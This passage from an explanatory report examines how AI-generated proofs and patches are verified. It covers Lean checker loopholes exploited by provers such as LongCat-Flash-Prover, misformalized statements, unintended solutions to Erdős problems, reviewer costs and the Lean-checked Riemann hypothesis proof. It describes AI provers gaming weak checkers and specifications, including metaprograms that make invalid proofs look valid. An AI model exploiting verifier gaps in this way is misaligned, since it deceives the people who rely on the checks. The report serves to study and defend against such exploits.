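The second step is stronger than comparing the theorem's text. In the Putnam example, the exported definition of "divides" would differ between the two files, so comparator would reject the solution. The third step stops added axioms, and a file that makes Lean stop early has no theorem to export. Together, the steps should block all nine of LongCat-Flash-Prover's patterns.

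Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but say it would not address the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. This seems too pessimistic if the bug left no properly checked theorem, because comparator would then have had nothing valid to replay.

Comparator is still vulnerable to bugs in the kernel itself, such as the Collatz bug. According to Lean's release notes, an external checker such as nanoda protects against such bugs. That checker is optional, according to Reservoir, but the public website that runs comparator now uses it by default.

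Strict checks take more time, and some tools deliberately skip them. Axiom Math's *verify proof* trusts the Lean environment in order to handle large numbers of proofs. According to its documentation, a creative adversary could use metaprograms to make an invalid proof look valid, and users who face one are referred to stricter tools. A fast checker is most tempting in training, which requires a very large number of checks, but training also gives a model the most practice at finding the checker's gaps.

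Running the strict checker on only a random sample would take less compute. In LongCat-Flash-Prover's case, ten proofs would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the problem, since the chance that ten accepted proofs from the first model would all pass the parser is about 1 in 270,000. But if only one accepted proof in 200 were invalid, a sample of ten would miss the problem 95% of the time.

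Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter mode that also runs four other checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of False.

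The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular, though other checkers can repeat the check. A compiler bug could also make con-leche misbehave even if its algorithm is correct. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

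Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, had 36 entries by December, according to Breitner. They include checkers written in Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. When Levent Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean community used con-leche to help check it.

Proofs of less famous theorems get less attention. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated code needs further tests before saying a proof is "checked in Lean" means much, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

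## How often do AI provers prove a statement nobody meant?

When a formal statement differs in meaning from the informal claim behind it (misformalization), a prover can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that a translation can compile in Lean, and even have a proof, and still alter the meaning of its source.

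### How a Lean statement goes wrong

Suppose someone wants to state that two different natural numbers never have the same square, and writes that the difference between the squares is never zero:

```
theorem squares_differ (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≠ b) : a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 ≠ 0
```

Here a and b are natural numbers, h is the assumption that they differ, and the part after the last colon is the claim. The claim is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. If a is 1 and b is 2, then 1 − 4 gives 0, and a prover can use this to disprove the theorem immediately.

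A correct version keeps ℕ and claims that a² ≠ b². Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, would make subtraction work normally, but 1 and −1 would then be a counterexample, since they differ and have the same square.

A mistake in a definition can also make a theorem vacuously true. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes a large collection of open and solved problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. One of its definitions was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that began "if a polynomial has only odd coefficients" would have been true whatever its conclusion. The maintainers fixed the definition by checking coefficients only up to the degree.

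Sometimes the solver could choose what the question means through its answer. If a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the kind of number, the answer is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0. By default, Lean determines the kind of number from both sides of the equation, including the solver's answer. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires the problem's author to specify the kind of number in advance.

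### Where the wrong statements come from

Firsching and colleagues classify 291 misformalizations that the project has fixed.

| Cause | Statements fixed |
|---|---|
| The Lean version misrepresents the source, for example by leaving out a condition | 140 (48%) |
| Lean's types or operations behave unexpectedly, as with subtraction | 103 (35%) |
| The source relies on a convention that it doesn't state | 23 (8%) |
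| The wording changed as later writers repeated the problem | 15 (5%) |
| Lean reads the syntax differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| The original problem is itself wrong | 1 (0.3%) |

The translation into Lean therefore accounts for 252 of the 291 errors, or 87%. Many of these errors presumably got past a reviewer, since the project requires someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. The figures don't give an error rate, because they leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

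Firsching and colleagues don't count how many of the 291 were found through an AI proof. They report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, and that people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. So for this prover and these problems, an accepted proof has usually meant that the statement was misformalized.

AlphaProof helped expose an ambiguity from the 1960s in Erdős problem 918. The problem asks for a certain infinite graph in which every subgraph of a given infinite size needs at most countably many colours to give neighbouring points different colours. One of the original papers includes the words "at most" and another omits them. Without them, the answer is trivially no, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour. That argument fails on a stricter reading, in which a subgraph must keep every edge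 between its points, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version too.

### Problems 728 and 124

The single case in the table's last row is problem 728. Like 918, it is one of hundreds of Paul Erdős's problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The question is whether a + b − n can exceed any chosen multiple of log n when a and b are both larger than some fixed fraction of n.

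Taken literally, the statement is trivial. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so one divides the other. With n = 100, the gap is 100, while log n is about 4.6. The corrected Lean statement also limits the gap from above, requiring it to lie between two chosen multiples of log n, which rules out the trivial solution for large n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how people settled on the intended version of a problem that was vaguely worded on its website. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof resolving one reading of the problem. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, had built it from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Users of the site's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version that forum users now regarded as the real problem.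 It did, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

Here the unintended reading caused a delay of only two days, partly because the models turned out to be able to solve the intended problem. But checking the proof in the kernel could not have shown which reading was right. Nobody can ask Erdős, so the forum had to decide what he would have accepted.

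A faulty statement can also be harmless. The Lean version of problem 124 mistakenly included an extra assumption, which made the theorem weaker than its author intended. Firsching and colleagues report that when Boris Alexeev had Aristotle prove it, the proof never used that assumption. The same argument therefore proves the theorem without it.

### Aletheia on 700 open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on how often a correct answer misses the intended question, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, so the specification was the text of each problem. A language-model verifier inside Aletheia checked the answers,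 followed by a team of mathematicians.

The verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212, for example because the question was open-ended, which left 200 with a clear verdict.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
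|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 79% were unintended solutions. The other 13 solved the intended problem. The existing literature already contained solutions for eight of these, and the specialists judged that none of the remaining five was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

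Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. For instance, "convolution" can mean combining sequences over pairs of positions that add up to n or over pairs that multiply to n. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. In other cases the website's copy of a problem contained an error, or Erdős had left something out.

The 79% therefore results partly from how Feng and colleagues set up the experiment. Adding the conventions to the prompt would have been easy, but it might not have been enough. Even if it had prevented 40 of the 50 unintended answers, 10 of the remaining 23 correct answers (43%) would still have been unintended.

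Anyone writing the problems in Lean would have had to choose one meaning for each term, but could have chosen wrongly or introduced new mistakes. Feng and colleagues concluded that an expert would still have to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

Many of the unintended answers were trivial, which makes them easy to suspect, but some were not. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as written, which took real work. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, so checking it against the source would not have revealed an error. The team learned that Erdős's own wording was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

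Feng and colleagues describe the last stage as the longest and most arduous. In it, they checked whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. The count of meaningful answers fell substantially during that stage, and fell again after outside experts saw the solutions. The literature search was the hardest part, so not all of this effort is evidence against the view that review takes little effort. But diagnosing faulty or misread problem statements also occasionally took considerable work.

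### Does the unintended share fall as provers improve?

A small number of faulty statements can produce most of the accepted proofs, because faulty statements are often much easier to settle than famous open problems. Suppose that a share m of the statements are faulty. The prover settles each faulty statement with probability t, in a way that the author would reject, and each faithful one with probability r. The share of accepted proofs that are unintended is then

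mt / (mt + (1 − m)r)

The table uses invented values of 10% for m and 70% for t.

| Chance of settling a faithful statement (r) | Unintended share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% |

The first row happens to fit Aletheia's results well, predicting 49 unintended solutions and about 13 intended ones on 700 problems. Other combinations of m and t would fit equally well, so the fit doesn't show that 10% of the problems were faulty or misread.

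If r rises while everything else stays the same, the unintended share falls, but not to zero. A perfect prover, which settles every statement, would still have an unintended share of m, and the only way to remove that remainder is to repair the statements. A better prover is also likely to settle more of the faulty statements. For example, a weak prover would never have solved the flawed version of problem 75. The number of unintended proofs can therefore grow even as their share shrinks.

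The unintended share can also rise again when people move on to harder problems. A prover might settle half of a set of known theorems but only 2% of a set of open conjectures. If 10% of the statements in each set were faulty, the unintended share would rise from 13% to 80% with the same prover.

There is some evidence that later results on open problems have been better than Aletheia's. A Google DeepMind agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that *Formal Conjectures* then contained, and settled nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, examined what those nine results meant. They came from seven problems:

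- Four problems were unambiguously resolved.
- For one, the result depended on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.
- One was settled in two of its three parts.
- For the last, the agent proved only a variant that Erdős had also posed.

None of the nine was meaningless. But the nine don't show how many other accepted proofs, if any, were left out of the count because they exposed a faulty statement.

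Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark started with better statements. Bloom chose 65 of the hardest and most interesting open problems, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. For 50 of these they used statements from *Formal Conjectures*, and where there were several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. They generated the other 18 with AI, and Bloom reviewed each one. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

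With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five problems in total. One was a 1931 question, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, about sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two are one example. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in any such set is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n.

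Adamczewski and Bloom treat all five results as solutions to the problems themselves, which would make the unintended share zero. But with only five results, even a true unintended share of 45% would leave about a 5% chance that all five were intended.

GPT-6 Astra tried 56 of the other conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If one of those statements had contained an easy loophole like the one in problem 728, a prover able to refute a conjecture from 1931 would probably have found it. This suggests that careful selection and review removed most of the easy loopholes. The failures are weaker evidence about faults like the one in problem 75, where the unintended version is also hard.

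The improvement since Aletheia can't be credited to stronger provers alone. The later studies used Lean, which requires somebody to choose definitions, and Bloom, who runs the website, selected or reviewed the statements in the benchmark. Both changes reduce m, while a stronger prover raises r. Because the studies changed all three at once, they can't separate the effects.

Because provers currently settle so few conjectures, even a few faulty statements matter. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the benchmark's conjectures with one attempt at each. If a prover settled every faulty statement and 3% of the faithful ones, a collection with 3% faulty statements would yield about as many unintended proofs as intended ones.

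In line with this calculation, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, consider an error in the statement more likely than a discovery when the kernel accepts a proof for an open problem. They review the statement before claiming anything, even though two AI reviewers checked every statement in their benchmark and standard automated proof methods could neither prove nor refute any of them. The benchmark has 200 problems in Lean, 90 of them still open.

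OpenAI's 722 papers, roughly 325 of which came with Lean code, would provide a much larger sample. But nobody had systematically tested that code when the Xena post appeared, so there is no share of unintended results to compare with Aletheia's 79%.

*Formal Conjectures* would allow a more controlled comparison. Its maintainers freeze versions of the collection and make corrections only in later ones. Researchers could run successive provers on the same old version, with the same budget, and count the accepted proofs of statements that were later corrected. Running the provers on the corrected version too would separate the effect of better provers from the effect of better statements.

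## How cheaply do checks and human reviewers catch unintended solutions?

The case that checks and reviewers can catch unintended solutions with little effort is strongest when finding a fault in the specification takes far less work than the search did. A search may try a million programs, but a reviewer has to look only at the one it delivers and can reject it for a single wrong output. If many tasks share a fault, one repair can protect all of them, as Meituan's parser did for LongCat-Flash-Prover. Reviewers can also examine a specification before any search runs, and software can do some of that work for a few cents.

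### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 checkers that look for common faults in Lean statements. One looks for divisions, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, which can change what a theorem means. It tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero, and raises a warning if it fails.

The checkers raised 4,833 warnings on 10,318 statements from five benchmarks, and could mechanically certify the fault in 398 cases. Neither number gives an error rate, because the statements come from 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F. Half of the certified faults were 199 facts that ProverBench declared as axioms, which a prover could "prove" just by citing them.

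But many certified faults don't give a prover an unintended solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with certified faults, and neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise pass rates instead. When people repaired such statements in ProofNet, the pass rates of the provers tested fell.

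Most warnings needed a further check, which language models did cheaply. On 55 warnings the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83% of the time for a total of $0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well for $0.42. At those prices, filtering all 4,833 warnings would cost between $8 and $37. But GPT-5.2, which was about as accurate as the other two, dismissed 7 of the 42 genuine warnings, so filtering this way misses some real problems.

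Checkers of this kind can't determine whether a Lean statement means the same as the informal problem. To test whether models can, the researchers gave them 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each, for a total of 552 judgments. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did this for $6.86. It flagged 91% of the real errors (recall), but only 24% of its flags were real errors (precision). Together with its overall accuracy of 54.6%, these figures imply that the set contained about 84 real errors, and that the model found about 77 of them and raised about 243 false alarms.

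A person must check all 320 flags, which cost seven dollars in computing to produce. If each check takes ten minutes, the flags require 53 hours of human work. Checking all 552 judgments by hand would take 92 hours at the same pace, so flagging saves less than half the time.

The problems in this set were also unusually likely to contain errors, because the researchers drew them from sources with labelled errors. If only 2% of judgments on a cleaner benchmark concerned real errors, and the model's error rates stayed the same, a reviewer would have to check about 29 flags for each real error. After dismissing 28 false alarms, the reviewer may well dismiss the real error too.

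The model was also much better at detecting some kinds of error than others. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.54 for wrong definitions but only 0.15 for Lean translations that misrepresent the problem. Detecting these mistranslations depends more on knowing what the author meant than detecting any other kind of error does.

### Vacuity, mutation and counterexamples

Other checks avoid that question by looking for specifications that hardly anyone would want. A *vacuity check* tests whether part of a formula could be replaced with anything at all without changing whether the system satisfies it. *LASA* (2025), on the verification of chip designs, gives the example "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds", which is true of any system in which p never happens. For instance, a server that never accepts a request satisfies "every request eventually gets a reply". The check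 would also flag the delivery robot that parks in the corridor, because the robot meets its specification whatever the specification says about parcels.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces an efficient version of this check to Beer and colleagues in 2001 and describes it as a standard step in commercial *model checkers*, which verify such formulas against a model of a system. The paper says nothing equivalent exists for the test suites and scripts used to score most AI agents.

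The Lean version of one CombiBench problem was vacuous because its assumptions contradicted each other. The problem concerns an endless word that repeats every N letters, where N is the shortest such period. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, but zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero letters always leaves it unchanged. A model proved the theorem from this contradiction without doing any of the combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement. In the audit, axioms and counterexamples account for 278 of the 398 certified faults, so at most 120 were vacuous theorems, or about 1% of the statements checked.

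*Mutation* means deliberately changing something to see whether the verdict changes. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies it to specifications. In one example, a vehicle must at some point within ten seconds either exceed a speed of 100 or go on to exceed 80 within another ten seconds. Deleting "exceed 100" doesn't change which behaviors satisfy the requirement, because anything faster than 100 is also faster than 80. Whoever wrote the requirement presumably included that condition for a reason, so the specification probably doesn't match what they intended.

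An engineer can also check a specification by mutating a correct program, which means deliberately introducing a bug. If a sorting program still passes after it is changed to drop the last number, the specification needs the permutation condition. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, used mutations among other methods. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests, or 20%. Some of those rejections may be wrong, because a new test can depend on how the developers' own fix happened to behave. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team reviewed all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 with such tests, and revised or removed those tests.

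A *counterexample search* tries specific values to try to refute a statement. According to an early CombiBench statement, the midpoints between 997 points in a plane always include at least 1,991 different points. The 997 points didn't have to be different, so putting them all in the same place leaves only one midpoint. The audit's counterexample checker tries small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, and refuted 79 statements.

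These checks take little enough effort to run on every specification. But none would have caught the flaw in Erdős problem 75, because the problem as written was a substantive question.

### How well people and tools judge repair patches

Program repair offers the best data on human reviewers, because several studies had people judge the same patches. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, recruited 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers judged each patch by comparing it with the fix the software's own developers had made.

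All five developers agreed on 62% of the patches. A majority agreed on 187 of the 189, calling 152 wrong and 35 correct. The average agreement between two developers, corrected for chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement seems to have come from carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 of the dissenters to look again, and five of the eight who replied changed their minds.

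Each developer spent up to an hour on 27 patches, or about two minutes per patch, but they could see the right answer. In *Program Repair* (2022), people who were still trying to fix the bug took 8.9 minutes on average to judge a patch. Wrong patches that passed the tests made them slower and less accurate. When a correct patch was available, their precision was 100% with two of the tools but 60% with PraPR. PraPR shows users every patch that passes the tests, which averaged five in this experiment.

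Researchers who build repair tools often label the patches themselves. A majority of Le and colleagues' panel rejected 10 of 43 patches that such researchers had labeled correct. Those researchers had reason to hope that the patches worked, as many people do when they review the output of their own search.

Automated classifiers have done worse than their creators' tests suggested. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with a developer who reads the passing patches in random order. Random order did better in 71 to 96% of cases, depending on the classifier, partly because there is often little to filter. An earlier study it cites ran ten repair tools for three hours and found a median of two different patches per tool for each bug. If one of the two is correct, a developer reading at random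 finds it after 1.5 patches on average, so even a perfect classifier would spare the developer only half a patch of reading.

This supports the view that review takes little effort, though for an unexpected reason. There is so little to read that reviewers can read all of it. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants to remove people from the process. A filter can also discard good patches. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a filter called PATCH-SIM cut the number of cases where the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127. A newer filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

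A stronger search can also make an existing filter worse. Because most repair tools stop at the first passing patch, the datasets used to develop filters contain few of the patches that a longer search would reach. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, had PraPR try every patch in a large search space. It produced 1,988 that passed the tests, of which 83 were correct. (A rule that rejected every patch would be right 96% of the time and of no use to anybody.)

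Several filters assumed that correct patches resemble the original code more than wrong ones do, which did not hold on the new dataset. PATCH-SIM had originally kept all 29 correct patches in its test set and rejected 56% of the wrong ones. On the part of the new dataset that it could handle, it rejected three of ten correct patches and 43% of the wrong ones. This is some of the better evidence that exploitation grows with optimizer strength, because a more extensive search found wrong patches that the existing filters were worse at recognising. However, the new dataset also covers more software projects, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

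### What experts miss

Experts also write faulty specifications. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three projects that had produced distributed systems with machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the proofs' guarantees.

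The bugs were in the specifications, in the tools around the verifier, and in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking there. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can promise too little or too much. For example, it may misstate whether the system can carry out the same request twice.

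This result gives some support to both views. The proofs held, so reviewers could have skipped the protocols and concentrated on a much smaller area. But verification specialists wrote these specifications, and outsiders took months to find what the specialists had missed. The study also didn't run a search to exploit the bugs, so it shows how many bugs expert review leaves but not how many a strong search would use.

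*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a more recent case, a Lean library of about 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory. People planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of them, with about 500 hours of supervision. Three false statements got through several rounds of the AI reviewing its own work. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can fail when the curve both rises and falls. The agent kept reporting that its proofs were unfinished and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. Nobody questioned the statements themselves until a person built counterexamples.

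Zhang and colleagues call a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure they encountered. In these three cases, though, the agent never finished the proofs, and a sound kernel would not have accepted them. A false statement mostly wastes time, but a true statement that the author didn't intend is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Many of the answers that specialists had to sort through for Aletheia were of this kind.

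Their advice applies to both kinds of fault. They recommend having a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, looking for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality, and treating repeated failure to prove a statement as a reason to recheck it.

### Exploits that nobody noticed

Review looks better than it is because the record contains only the exploits that somebody noticed. Suppose a search produces 100 exploits, of which 60 would take reviewers an hour each to find and 40 would take 100 hours each. If reviewers never spend more than an hour on any one exploit, the record will contain only the first 60, and reviewers will appear to have caught every exploit within an hour. But they would have missed 40% of them, and finding those would have taken another 4,000 hours.

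The problem affects measurements of checkers as well as anecdotes. In the Lean audit, the known errors came from community reports and corrections in later versions of the benchmarks. GPT-5.2's recall of 0.91 therefore applies only to errors that people had already noticed, and its recall on errors nobody had noticed may be much lower.

One way to estimate the share of faults that reviewers miss is to plant some. Suppose someone plants 50 faults in a set of specifications, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 natural ones. If natural faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers also found 80% of the natural faults, so there were 15 and they missed three. That assumption is weak because people tend to plant faults they can easily imagine.

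Known faults can replace planted ones in measuring how many faults a check catches. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) ran randomly generated tests on 638 patches that earlier researchers had labelled. According to Wu and colleagues, the tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong, or 72%. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct, and inspection showed that ten of those were wrong. If the tests also catch 72% of the wrong patches that were labelled correct, about 14 of the 257 were wrong, or 5%.

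Two independent audits of the same material can also be used to estimate the total number of errors, by the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals. Le and colleagues ran two test generators on their 189 patches. DiffTGen exposed 27 wrong patches and Randoop 31, with seven in common. Randoop therefore found 7 of DiffTGen's 27, or 26%. If it found 26% of all the wrong patches, there were about 120.

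The developers' panel counted 152, so the estimate was a fifth too low. It was still much closer than the 51 patches that the two tools found between them. Such estimates usually come out low because faults that are easy for one checker to catch tend to be easy for the other.

The same method works on the audit of SWE-bench Verified by Wang, Pradel and Liu. Wu and colleagues calculate that the model-written tests had flagged 45 of the 68 wrong patches that the full test suites exposed, or 66%. If those tests flag 66% of all wrong patches, the audit's estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong rises to about 13%. If every undecided patch is counted as wrong, the estimate rises from 31% to about 42%. Uncertainty about what counts as wrong therefore affects the estimate much more than the wrong patches that both checks missed.

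The table lists cases where work that had passed one check was checked again. The miniF2F row covers a version whose statements people had audited and repaired by hand.

| Earlier check | Approved | Second check | Rejected by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by builders of repair tools | 43 patches | Panel of developers | 10 (23%) |
| Labels in earlier repair studies | 257 patches | Random tests, then inspection | 10 (4%) |
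| Human audit of miniF2F | 488 statements | Lean checkers | 8 certified faults (1.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified's tests | 11,041 patches | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (20%) |

These shares come from very different material, so the ranking means little. The miniF2F figure is surely too low, because the Lean checkers can certify only the crudest faults. None of the four compares a weak search with a strong one on the same tasks, which is necessary to find out whether the missed share grows with optimizer strength.

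Second checks are sometimes wrong too. The random tests flagged 16 supposedly correct patches, and six of those flags were false alarms. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* also describes a patch that outside experts judged wrong but that turned out to be correct after further discussion.

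## Does review cost more as solutions grow longer and harder to read?

Most of the patches in the repair studies were a few lines long, so a developer could judge one in minutes. AI systems now produce proofs millions of lines long and programs thousands of lines long. Whether these take more effort to review depends on what the reviewer has to read.

A person reviewing a machine-checked proof needs to read only the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is, because the kernel checks everything else. But if a program passes an incomplete specification, someone has to study the program itself, because any part of it might do something the specification doesn't cover.

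Suppose a sorting program is 10,000 lines long and its specification requires only that the output be in order. A reviewer has to read the program to find out whether it ever drops a number. If the specification also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, and a verifier has proved that the program meets both conditions, the reviewer only has to read the two conditions, unless running time matters.

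### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten minutes a page, one person working full time would need about 20 years to read that many.

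The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Nobody had read it. The human part of the review concerned the statement, which is short. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, ζ, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. Mathlib's version, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if

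- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1.

The last condition is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

A reviewer also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes work on the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis. It appeared in a journal 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have chosen the wording to suit the proof. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* shows how a definition can go wrong. It deliberately omits the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns relatives of ζ called Dedekind zeta functions. Mathlib defines these by an infinite series, and Lean returns 0 where the series doesn't converge. The obvious formal statement would count all those points as zeros,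 so it would be false.

The reviewers then had to confirm that the 17 million lines proved the statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. The community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Sutherland also checked that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out altered definitions that would change the statement's meaning.

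Computers did the rest of the checking. In Sutherland's runs, nanoda checked the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo describes compiling every file, searching the source for anything that could add an unproved assumption, listing the axioms, and replaying the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda. None of these checks found an error.

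Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran both mathematicians' checks. This is less worrying than a model judging its own argument, because the verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled. Rubinstein found that the rewritten proof had the same theorem statements, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Anyone who had reviewed the original statements therefore had nothing new to read. The rewrite saved computing time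 instead. Jay reports that building the proof took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server before the rewrite, and one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine afterwards.

Machine checking takes more computing resources as proofs grow longer, sometimes more than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

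Understanding the proof takes far more work than certifying it. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI tools, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained every definition it needed. But Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new code even without a proof.

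Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of it in 2026. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, including those of the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully, and he considers the fact that the proof exists by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

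A proof is better evidence against some errors in the definitions than against others. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still provable, so a proof wouldn't reveal the error.

Short formal statements can also differ from the informal results they accompany. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement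 captures the informal one.

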